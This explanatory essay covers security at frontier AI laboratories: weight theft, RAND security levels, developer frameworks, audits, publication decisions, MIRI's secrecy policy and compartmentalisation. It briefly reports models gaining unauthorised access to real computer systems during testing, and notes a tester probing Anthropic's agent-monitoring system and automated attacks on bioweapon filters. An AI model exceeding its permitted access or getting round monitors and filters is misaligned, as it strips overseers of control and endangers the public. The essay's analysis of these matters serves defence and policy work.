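Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that only a government could protect the most advanced AI from a state that made stealing it a top priority. Governments can vet people intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on long experience of state attacks. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably steal an AI model's weights even after a private company's crash programme to improve security, and that reducing the chance of theft below 10% would require something close to a government project.

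Aschenbrenner also predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but outsiders can't tell whether he was right, because a state would hide a successful theft and Chinese researchers can make the same discoveries themselves.

Nevo bases the case for government action on two weaknesses of the market. First, a company bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. Even careful managers would face both problems, so better advice to companies wouldn't solve them.

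Nevo proposes a two- to three-year national effort led by the White House. The NSA would help companies find flaws in their software, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund research on proving that programs are secure. The government would first build small secure data centres that could run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does with its national laboratories.

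The aim is to have the tools ready, not necessarily to use them all. Nevo argues that preparing them wouldn't by itself slow AI progress. This seems plausible for research and pilot projects, but less so for new chip features and large buildings, which take engineers and money away from other work even if nobody activates SL5.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a less ambitious proposal. Companies would first have to tell the government how they protect their training and weights. The rules would become stricter as models grew more capable, and intelligence agencies might help companies that needed SL4 or SL5. This would cost much less at the start, but it might delay the buildings and chips that take longest to prepare.

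Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the US government should treat laboratory security as a national security duty rather than leave it to private business decisions. The White House launched an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in October 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Its stated aims, to keep the US ahead in AI and protect the public's interests, are much broader than preventing theft.

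### Objections to a national effort

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota for a secret project. The Manhattan Project could isolate its scientists at Los Alamos, but a modern project would compete for staff with wealthy technology companies. Nevo replied that only small groups would face the strictest rules, which answers much of this objection if the project mainly needs to protect model weights.

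Others object that tight security would slow American laboratories too much. Aschenbrenner answers that keeping 90% of the country's speed is better than going at full speed while rivals steal everything. His argument holds only if theft would otherwise be extensive. If rivals would steal only 5% of the advances, a 10% slowdown would reduce the country's lead more than the theft would.

The government's own record is another reason for doubt. Aschenbrenner admits that it isn't perfect, and his list of known successful foreign hacks includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. A vetting programme collects information about debts, relatives and foreign contacts, which a spy could use to choose whom to pressure.

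*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* considers government involvement probably necessary but warns that it carries its own risks. For example, a government that owned the only data centres secure enough for advanced models could decide which companies used them and on what terms. Smaller steps, such as sharing warnings about foreign operations or lending expert testers, would give developers some of the benefit without giving the government control of the models.

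### Why partial protection is still worth having

A developer that can't stop every state can still greatly reduce the number of adversaries able to steal from it. At SL3 the remaining threat comes mainly from states, and at SL4 mainly from their top-priority operations. Having fewer such adversaries matters particularly for a model that could help people make weapons. Theft by a rival great power would be serious, but that country would have its own reasons to keep the model from spreading, whereas a criminal might sell it to anyone.

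Better protection also makes states choose their targets more carefully. One OC5 operation can cost as much as 100 OC4 operations. A state that has to use its best people and tools on one laboratory can't use them elsewhere at the same time, and may decide the laboratory isn't worth attacking.

Delay can be nearly as useful as prevention. If better security reduces the annual chance of theft from 50% to 20%, and the risk stays constant, the average wait before a theft rises from two years to five. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months, a thief who gets a model three years later could train an equally good one with less than a twentieth of the original computing power. The theft would therefore save the thief much less computing power, though a dangerous model could still do harm.

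Finally, an attacker who has to pass more barriers is more likely to leave evidence. A state may need to exploit several zero-days, recruit an employee and enter a guarded building. If the developer notices any of these steps, software makers can fix the flaws, police can arrest the agent, and the government can respond before the operation is complete. Discovering the theft afterward still helps, because the developer and its government then know that someone else has the model.

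Aschenbrenner rejected fatalism for a similar reason. He thought that in 2024 China probably hadn't yet made its most extreme espionage efforts, so American laboratories only had to improve their security faster than China improved its spying. States have had more reason to make such efforts since then. According to an undated estimate in FAR.AI's talk *Security*, most leading developers are somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, so they can shut out many adversaries with measures that few experts dispute.

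Partial protection has to be balanced, however. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for gaps elsewhere. A developer that can afford a shielded server room or proper control of its contractors' accounts, but not both, should usually choose account control, because criminals as well as spies can use a stolen password.

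## Judging whether a developer's security matches its threat

Customers, investors and regulators can't inspect a developer's data centre or read its access logs, so they have to start with what the developer says about its own security. Many of these statements are too vague to be proved wrong; "industry-leading security", for example, could describe almost any company. A statement like "a criminal gang could not steal our weights" specifies an asset and an adversary, so a good team of testers might be able to prove it false.

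### What the leading developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* call for stronger protection as the companies' models become more capable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) and a 186-page Anthropic report on its models' risks give more detail on security. A security blogger summarised the Anthropic report in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

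| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries it aims to stop | Criminal groups, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies | Insiders; no particular outside adversary |
| Adversaries it excludes | Sophisticated insiders; states with new combinations of zero-days | None stated |
| Capabilities that call for more | Replacing rare weapons experts; automating AI research | "High" or "Critical" ability, for example in biology or hacking |
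| What it then promises | At least its current protections, plus security research and fuller records | Security controls at High; safeguards during development at Critical |

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Despite the similar name, they don't correspond to RAND's SL3, which should also stop insiders. Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic excluded from the threats ASL-3 was meant to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It then excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and it thought a trick that defeats the model's safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. But a single thief could give many people access by posting the model publicly, as someone did with Llama. Readers of the policy have also disagreed about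 whether the exclusion covers cloud companies' staff who can physically reach the machines.

At both of the higher thresholds in the table, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, but only as a standard for the whole industry. It doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone, arguing that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing to go public that it had met one of these thresholds, the one for automated AI research, based on what it expected of future models. It had not claimed to be at SL4 when it met that threshold.

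The recommendation is also less strict than it sounds. At that threshold, Anthropic wants to ensure that theft wouldn't significantly raise the risk of catastrophic harm, even harm from users backed by top-tier states. SL4 isn't meant to stop states' top-priority operations, so it would be enough only if the strongest states had accepted binding safety rules. Anthropic allows for this, because it wouldn't count developers or states under such rules as threats to each other's weights.

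*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

OpenAI's promises are harder to test. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the appendix on security at High capability consists mostly of themes, such as "Zero Trust", the principle that being inside the network shouldn't by itself give anyone access. The framework also didn't specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical capability. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety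 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI then tightened network access and permissions across its research systems while it prepared a new version of the framework.

The Frontier Governance Framework is more concrete. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access, limits how fast anyone can query the model's parameters, and screens its staff. But the framework gives no RAND level and doesn't link any of these measures to a particular capability, so readers can't tell which adversaries the measures are meant to stop.

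The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale directly. They recommended SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that automate that research. These recommendations were also for the whole field.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. It sets no minimum level of security, so a developer with modest protections can meet the requirement by describing them honestly. A vague framework is also easier to comply with than a precise one.

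The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to define which adversaries their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a public summary of the document the company keeps under the Code, so the full document may name adversaries that the summary omits.

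METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer might write to satisfy both sets of rules. The imaginary developer encrypts unreleased weights, limits unmonitored access to them inside the company, and takes measures against insiders. These duties don't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download a better model for free, but it makes less sense for tampering, because an attacker could put a backdoor into a mediocre model that many businesses use.

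METR also includes a promise that outsiders could check, because it combines a measurable ability, a security level and a deadline. The imaginary developer must reach SL3 before developing a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median expert eight hours. METR offers this promise only as an illustration, and the Code doesn't prescribe it.

### Where outsiders think the companies stand

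No developer publishes enough detail for an outsider to work out its security level, so the available estimates are informed guesses. Two come from the talks *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* and *Security*, and the others come from the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* and Rosen and Covino's policy memo *After Mythos*.

| Who | When | Estimate for leading companies | Basis |
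|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Ladish, formerly on Anthropic's security team | February 2024 | Most between SL2 and SL3 | An "informed guess" |
| Lisa Thiergart, co-lead of the SL5 Task Force | May 2025 | Most finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; some much lower, a few perhaps starting on SL4 | Personal estimate |
| *Closing the AI Security Gap* | 2026 | Broadly SL3, with some SL4 measures | Company documents and reported incidents |
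| Rosen and Covino | 2026 | Most vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals | Not stated |

None of these estimates is based on an audit or assigns a level to a named company. The two from 2026 also conflict, because a company at SL3 should be able to stop most criminal syndicates. Together, the estimates suggest that the typical company gained less than one level in about two years, but this trend is uncertain because each estimate comes from a different source with different information.

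A single security level can mislead, as Anthropic's case shows. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic lets only approved programs run, which is an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its systems, but it enforces the limit in the network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. Yet because Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it defends against, it could have some SL4 measures and still not be at SL3.

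The same essay argues that companies should protect some models more strongly than those they sell. For research, developers keep versions without safeguards and versions trained to misbehave. A thief might prefer one of these to the public model. An outsider should therefore ask whether a stated security level covers every copy or only the product.

### What counts as evidence

Independent audits are the most common outside evidence. OpenAI cites ISO 27001 certification, for which an auditor checks that a company has a working system for managing security risks, and SOC 2 Type II audits, which test whether particular controls operated over several months. Both can catch carelessness, such as accounts that stay open after people leave. But neither auditor tries to steal the weights, and the company largely chooses which systems the audit covers. A certificate for the customer service platform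 is little evidence that the research cluster is secure, so an outsider should ask for the audit's scope as well as its result.

Hiring testers to attack a developer's systems shows more directly whether its security matches the threat. Anthropic's list of planned measures from October 2024 included outside testers who would simulate insiders and supply-chain attacks (Anthropic, 2026). The company also planned to set out fake model weights as bait, which would reveal an intruder who touched them.

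Stopping a few test attacks is only weak evidence of good security. If testers make three independent attempts to steal the weights and all three fail, the chance of success could still be as high as 63% per attempt, since an attack that works 63% of the time fails three times in a row about 5% of the time. After 20 failures, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 14%. A developer would need 59 failures in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it stops at least 95% of such attacks. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers no better than the testers.

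The testers' resources matter for the same reason. The August report describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This was an OC2 operation by headcount and time, although an invited tester presumably gets more help than a real attacker. If the test had found nothing, that would have been weak evidence that the system could withstand an intelligence service with 100 people and a year to work.

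An exercise may also test something other than theft. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated attack system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. The entrants were trying to get past the filters that block customers' requests for help with biological weapons. The result shows that the company works hard on preventing misuse, but it isn't evidence of how well the company protects its model weights from theft.

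Incident disclosures show how defences perform against real failures, but readers have to check what each figure measures. Response time, for example, starts at detection, so a company that detects few incidents can still report a very fast response. Anthropic ended unauthorised access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the model had already been reachable for roughly two weeks.

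Some failures also remove the evidence needed to assess them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's safeguards. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed conversations it had kept and found no concerning misuse, but it had no filter records for that period to consult.

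A developer's disclosure can be accurate but incomplete. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that the company hadn't fully answered questions about which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered, or whether there had been any other incidents.

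Counting incidents also makes developers that disclose their failures look less secure. A company that discloses ten failures may be safer than one that discloses none, because it has at least found them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats a run of lapses at Anthropic in early 2026 as a sign of weak basic security, which may be right, since journalists and outsiders revealed some of them.

Staffing is cruder evidence, but it is difficult to fake. Ladish recalls that Anthropic's security team had two part-time members in 2022 and a few dozen people by early 2024. Two part-time employees can't watch a network around the clock, so a very small team is enough to disprove an ambitious claim, but a large team doesn't confirm one because the company may have added machines and staff even faster. Spending can be judged the same way. Ladish guesses, without much confidence, that SL5 would take about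 a third of an AI company's budget. If that is even roughly right, a developer that spends 2% on security falls far short of it.

### Proving security without helping attackers

A developer that published everything outsiders want to know about its security would also help thieves. Anthropic's August report lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to the weights. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the controls but redacted the caveats and didn't reveal which six they concern. Readers therefore know that more than half of the controls have some weakness, but can't tell whether the weaknesses are trivial. Anthropic's February report devoted about two of its more than 100 pages to weight security, and the company redacted one appendix entirely.

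Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. By that standard, a developer loses little by naming the adversaries it plans for, the kinds of controls it uses and the scope of its audits. It also loses little by admitting that no AI company can reliably keep states out, since states probably know this already. Unfixed flaws and the rules that decide which behaviour sets off an alarm are more like the key, so developers have good reason to keep them secret. They can usually describe a flaw once they have fixed it.

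Confidential review lets someone outside the company see what the public version of a risk report redacts. Anthropic requires it when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the conclusions. At least one reviewer must see each section, with only legally necessary redactions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether the redactions were reasonable.

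A reviewer with confidential access can still criticize a developer publicly. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and METR still concluded publicly that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. The review covered automated research, but the same arrangement could work for security.

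This review has some weaknesses as a test of security. Anthropic requires reviewers to be experts in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, not in defending data centres. It can divide a report among specialists and give the relevant part to a security expert, but its policy doesn't require it to. The reviewers also assess a document, and a well-argued document may describe controls that fail in practice. Anyone who holds the unredacted version also becomes a target. Anthropic seems to have had a similar concern about its own staff. In July 2026 it stopped promising the fully unredacted report to all employees with regular clearance, and now promises it to at least 200.

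Governments could take on part of this work. Rosen and Covino propose that the US government accredit independent auditors of AI developers, and that the NSA help companies detect threats. Accreditation would give outsiders some assurance about an auditor they can't check themselves. An NSA partnership would bring in people who know what state attackers can do, but foreign customers might not be reassured that American intelligence had examined the system.

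### Questions to put to a developer

Anthropic publishes enough about its security for an outsider to answer many of these questions from its documents:

| Question | Anthropic's published answer |
|---|---|
| Which assets does the claim cover? | Mainly model weights; its goals also include protecting training from tampering |
| Which adversaries can it not stop? | Sophisticated insiders, and states with new combinations of zero-days |
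| What would make it raise the level? | Defined capabilities, but it promises SL4 at none of them unless competitors' conduct or its own lead allows |
| What will improve, and by when? | A "strong majority" of a list of security improvements, by July 2027; areas added in October 2026 include the physical security of data centres |
| Who has tried to break in, and with what resources? | One METR employee tested the monitoring of AI agents for three weeks; it planned outside attack exercises in 2024 |
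| What has gone wrong, and who noticed? | Several incidents, with some details redacted or disputed |
| Who outside the company has seen the unredacted version? | Reviewers must see it under the conditions above |

The answer on adversaries is the best of these because it is specific and unflattering. The answer on improvements is much weaker. Anthropic could miss some of the improvements and still complete a "strong majority", it has redacted parts of the public roadmap, and it describes its targets as public goals rather than hard commitments. It also warns that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

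Anthropic's published updates show how its plans change. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research work under extreme security, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototype mainly tested how much such a network would reduce productivity, and the company hadn't focused on physical security to match. It therefore shows that Anthropic is preparing for stronger adversaries, but not that it could stop one today.

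A customer worried about criminals should follow up on the fifth question by asking for the results of attack exercises against the weights, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. A customer worried about a foreign intelligence service needs no further evidence to decide, because Anthropic has said it doesn't claim to stop the most capable services. That customer can still limit the damage by sharing less with the developer.

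## Deciding what to keep secret and from whom

An AI company may be able to keep a training method from a student, a small criminal group or many start-ups by not publishing it. This makes little difference to an intelligence service that already reads the company's email, because the service can read the unpublished draft.

A project has to decide whom it is hiding something from and how that adversary would otherwise find out. Withholding papers works against people who would learn from them. Hiding the project's existence works against adversaries who choose their targets, until they hear of it. Dividing information among the staff limits what an insider, or a thief using an insider's account, can take. Against a state that is already looking, the project has to escape notice altogether or raise its security to SL4 or SL5, because silence isn't enough.

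RAND's security levels are little help in deciding what to publish. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a developer should share, and their benchmarks don't include reviews of staff publications until SL4. A company that wants to keep an idea from people who only read papers needs these reviews at a much lower level, since most of those people are amateurs or small groups. Reviewing a paper also costs far less than shielding a room.

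### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Publishing a method can help both people who want to misuse it and people who want to prevent misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a test for judging which effect is larger.

A project has to judge whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another, and whether they could use it. A paper may contain everything an attacker needs, or it may be useless without expensive equipment and skills that it doesn't teach. Defensive research can also help attackers, who may study a detection system to learn how to evade it.

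For defenders, the project considers the same two points and three more: how many people would start working on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how cheaply it could reach everyone who needs it.

Publication does most for attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use an idea but not to discover it. One way to estimate an attacker's gain is to multiply the chance that they could use the idea by the chance that they wouldn't have found it anyway. These figures are illustrative:

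| Reader | Could use the idea | Would find it anyway | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Well-equipped criminal group | 80% | 10% | 72% |
| Leading state laboratory | 100% | 90% | 10% |

The number of readers also matters. If 1,000 amateurs read the paper, about 50 gain an ability they would otherwise lack, compared with about seven out of ten criminal groups. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging publication only by its effect on the most capable states, since withholding a paper affects those states least.

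Who benefits from a release depends on what it contains. An insight alone mostly helps skilled groups that had nearly found it themselves. Code mainly helps less skilled groups, because skilled groups can write their own from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train the model. A project can therefore publish a general result without the code, or give a tool only to defenders.

People who argue for openness in AI often cite computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing works there because software fixes are often quick to write, solve the problem completely and reach users automatically, and because attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves.

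Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys and change the locks. A design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help other countries protect themselves from one. Shevlane and Dafoe take a related point from the legal scholar Peter Swire, that armies keep the positions of their land mines secret because outsiders can teach them little about where to put the mines, whereas outside programmers often improve published software.

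Many misuses of AI are closer to the master key than to the software flaw. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice, and no update can change that habit. Software might detect fake voices, but a company using it would have to monitor calls and put up with false alarms.

A university team built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, to study the threat. When the team filtered out the articles its detector could recognise as fake, the detector did worse on the rest until it was retrained on many new examples. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering, which is a reason not to publish the detector.

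Writing in 2020, when much of the debate was about fake text, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. The comparison with computer security fits better for a method that helps models find software flaws, because defenders can use the method to find and fix flaws first. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, so giving the method to major software makers some months before publishing it looks better than publishing it immediately or never.

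Some researchers think withholding is futile. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, and later released them in stages. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that many groups may be able to rebuild a model from a paper, but very few outside AI research could have come up with the original ideas. Because the students worked from a published method, their copy is good evidence against withholding only the weights but weak evidence against withholding the method as well.

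Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish soon. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If twenty laboratories are close to the same dangerous discovery and each publishes because the others might, the discovery becomes public even if all twenty would have preferred to keep it quiet. Their rule is harder to follow for a laboratory whose rivals clearly intend to publish, because its silence then delays the news by a few months at most.

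The test covers only deliberate misuse. Open research also brings economic and scientific benefits, which may justify publishing something even if it helps attackers more than defenders.

### Staying unnoticed

A project that can't yet afford strong security may hope that no capable adversary notices it. This can work for a while, since a state is unlikely to mount a serious operation against a group it has never heard of.

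Such obscurity is fragile because anyone who knows about the project can reveal it to an adversary, by accident or on purpose. If each person has a 1% chance of doing so each year, a secret known to ten people has a 90% chance of lasting one year and a 61% chance of lasting five. With 100 people, it has only a 37% chance of lasting one year.

A project's staff can change a leaked password, but they can't restore the project's obscurity once an intelligence service learns it exists. They may not realize this has happened, because a spy who hears about the project at a conference leaves no trace on its computers. It makes sense to treat obscurity as a delay of unknown length and to use the time to put other protections in place.

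Secrecy can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He took the silence as a sign of a secret weapons project and urged Stalin to start a Soviet one. Outsiders might detect an AI project in the same way if several well-known researchers stop publishing after they join it, or if a company that normally talks about its work refuses to discuss one team.

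A team's refusal to discuss its work reveals less when teams without secrets also refuse. Suppose one of a company's 50 teams has something worth stealing. If only that team refuses to describe its work, a spy can tell which team to target. If 24 other teams refuse as well, a spy who picks one of the silent teams at random has only a 4% chance of choosing the right one. Meaningless codenames and blanket "no comment" rules work the same way. But the 24 other teams lose outside advice they could safely have had, and a start-up with a single team has no others to hide it among.

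### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit that in 2018 worked mainly on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. That year it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

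Many of MIRI's reasons for secrecy were unrelated to spies. MIRI was in a hurry, and thought its researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas to a wide audience. It compared such ideas to the physicist Michael Faraday's notebooks, which were much less useful to other scientists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later derived from them. It also noted that many start-up founders find it easier to concentrate while their company is still secret.

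MIRI worried that its ideas might help people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. It explained the problem with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding error in a calculation, which makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster. MIRI would want to share insights like that as widely as possible. But probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, and MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of insight it would find.

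Some researchers had noticed that this uncertainty made them avoid ideas they hadn't yet checked for risks, and they reported thinking more freely on closed retreats. The new policy let them have the idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish.

MIRI was mainly worried about other AI researchers, who might use a good idea if they read about it but wouldn't break into an office to get it. Withholding papers works well against people like that.

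*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a November 2017 document by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, lists what a responsible project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky graded a project's ability to keep its ideas from spreading ("research closure") separately from its operational security.

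A project earns Yudkowsky's second-lowest grade for security if a staff member's little brother couldn't steal its work. An adequate project can stop major governments from stealing its work unnoticed, unless they make an unusual effort. That requires staff vetting like that for a government security clearance, and a guarded server room with no outside connection. He doubted that a project could seek military-grade protection without doing more harm than good, because it would have to trust whoever provided it.

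A project can do well on closure and badly on security, or the reverse. A group that publishes nothing but keeps its notes on poorly protected laptops has closure without security. The policy MIRI announced in 2018 was about closure, so it couldn't by itself have stopped a determined intelligence service.

### The dispute over secrets between colleagues

*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a 2021 post by a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes MIRI's internal rules. As MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner, many researchers began working on secret projects. Under one rule, researchers could not ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they could discuss their work with an executive, who would connect people with similar projects.

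Commenters disagreed about whether this secrecy made sense. One defended it, arguing that a powerful intelligence agency would hack or spy on MIRI if it believed MIRI was a year or two from AGI. Others pointed out that need-to-know rules are normal in military and intelligence work, where people may be unable to discuss some projects even with their own group. These rules don't have to imply distrust, because even a trustworthy person can make a mistake, and limiting what each person knows limits the damage.

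Critics replied that MIRI's researchers needed to talk to each other. If the researchers understood the dangers of AI unusually well, MIRI should have wanted them to be as productive as possible, and having to compare notes through an executive would slow them down. Even the commenter who raised the threat of intelligence agencies doubted that MIRI could reach AGI before a company like DeepMind, especially if its researchers didn't talk to each other. If MIRI was unlikely to get there first, an agency had little reason to target it.

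The former researcher's best argument was that the rule protected little. It hid only who was working on a secret project, and nobody could work out an AI technique from a list of names. MIRI could have let people admit to having a secret project without describing it. The names would help a spy decide whom to approach, but at such a small organisation a spy could learn a good deal by approaching everyone.

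The rule, as the post describes it, looks poorly suited to either threat. If no agency was interested in MIRI, the rule slowed research and at best prevented some careless talk. If an agency was about to break in, MIRI needed vetted staff and isolated machines far more than a ban on questions. However, the post is one person's account, and a commenter who defended the rule admitted not knowing how MIRI applied it.

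The post also describes pressure not to publish a forecast of when AGI would arrive, on the grounds that serious discussion might bring AGI closer. That is a weak reason for secrecy if the forecast uses only public information, since any intelligence service or large company can make its own.

### Making rules before there is anything to hide

Another commenter suggested a better reason to start keeping secrets early. By the time a group knows that it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to make rules for keeping it, because the discoverer may already have told many colleagues. Starting early also gives the group time to fix rules that don't work. The same reasoning applies to publication, since a project that holds an idea back can still release it later, which can't be undone.

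MIRI acknowledged that waiting also has drawbacks. The longer it held back a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it.

A project can get much of the benefit of secrecy without treating everything as dangerous. It could hold each new result for 30 days, while colleagues go on talking freely, and then publish it unless someone names an adversary who would gain from it and couldn't easily get it elsewhere. It could also agree in advance who will decide what to keep secret and where to keep the notes, and practise occasionally with an invented discovery.

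MIRI's own research under the policy went badly. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that its most promising private project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether to blame poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. They gave up partly because they felt they were moving too slowly. MIRI later made policy and communications its top focus.

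Soares didn't blame secrecy, and plenty of open research fails too. But most of MIRI's other work was also private by default, so outsiders can't test his explanations or learn which approaches to avoid. They also can't tell whether secrecy kept any spies out, because they don't know whether any tried to get in. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field*, describes a central organisation that is "open on the inside, closed to the outside" as valuable, but concludes that MIRI hasn't lived up to its potential in this respect.

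### Compartments from SL2 to SL5

A project that needs compartmentalisation can introduce it in stages. Compartmentalisation means giving each person or system access only to the information their work requires. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted strongly agreed that protecting insights depends on it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an imaginary laboratory with a valuable training recipe. Dr. Chen, a researcher on the data team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. At SL1 the laboratory has no compartments, so she can open the recipe and read it, and so can a thief who steals any employee's login.

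At SL2, only the recipe team and people with a clear need can open the recipe. Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the recipe team's leader. The leader gives Dr. Chen a summary that answers her question but omits the recipe. This relies on the managers' judgement, since no software checks what they share. A thief who takes over Dr. Chen's account gets the summary and her own team's files.

At SL3, each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, and software enforces the boundaries. Someone authorised to see the recipe writes the summary, which passes through a channel that records every transfer. The system raises an alert because nothing has passed between these two compartments before. An insider who tried to collect something from every team would trigger a series of these alerts.

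At SL4, two people have to approve the transfer. Because the compartments are encrypted separately, a thief who fully controls the data team's servers still can't read the recipe. Dr. Chen's copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it turned up at a competitor. Her computer's operating system also tracks any documents she bases on the summary and restricts where she can send those documents.

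At SL5, she doesn't even know who works on the recipe. She sends her request through administrators who can't see technical content. A security officer reviews the answer, and two people carry it to her compartment on a storage device, which the laboratory then wipes. No network connects the two compartments, so a state that has broken into one has to mount a separate operation against the other. Staff may have to wait through a cooling-off period before moving between the most sensitive compartments.

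MIRI's reported ban on asking colleagues about their work resembles this last stage. In RAND's scenario, staff may know who works in other compartments until SL5, when the laboratory also has isolated buildings and vetted staff. MIRI's arrangement depended on an executive who knew what many people were working on. A spy who recruited that executive could have learned about all those projects, whereas the administrators in RAND's scenario would have much less to reveal.

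Compartments limit how much a thief gets, but they don't necessarily make theft less likely. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, each with a 1% chance each year of losing what they know to a spy. If everyone can read everything, the laboratory has a 63% chance of losing all its insights within a year. If it divides the insights among five sealed compartments of 20 people, the chance that at least one compartment leaks is still 63%. But each compartment has only an 18% chance of leaking, and the chance of losing all five is about one in 5,000.

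These figures are optimistic because executives and system administrators often have access to several compartments, and a spy would try to recruit them first. Compartments also prevent most conversations between colleagues about their work. Of the 4,950 possible pairs among 100 people, only 950 would share a compartment.

Each organisation has to decide where to put the boundaries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several, such as separating model architecture from data processing, current abilities from future plans, or general methods from those that apply to dangerous capabilities. A small laboratory could reasonably start by separating the methods for dangerous capabilities, since the rest of its staff could then keep working together.

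### Matching secrecy to the adversary

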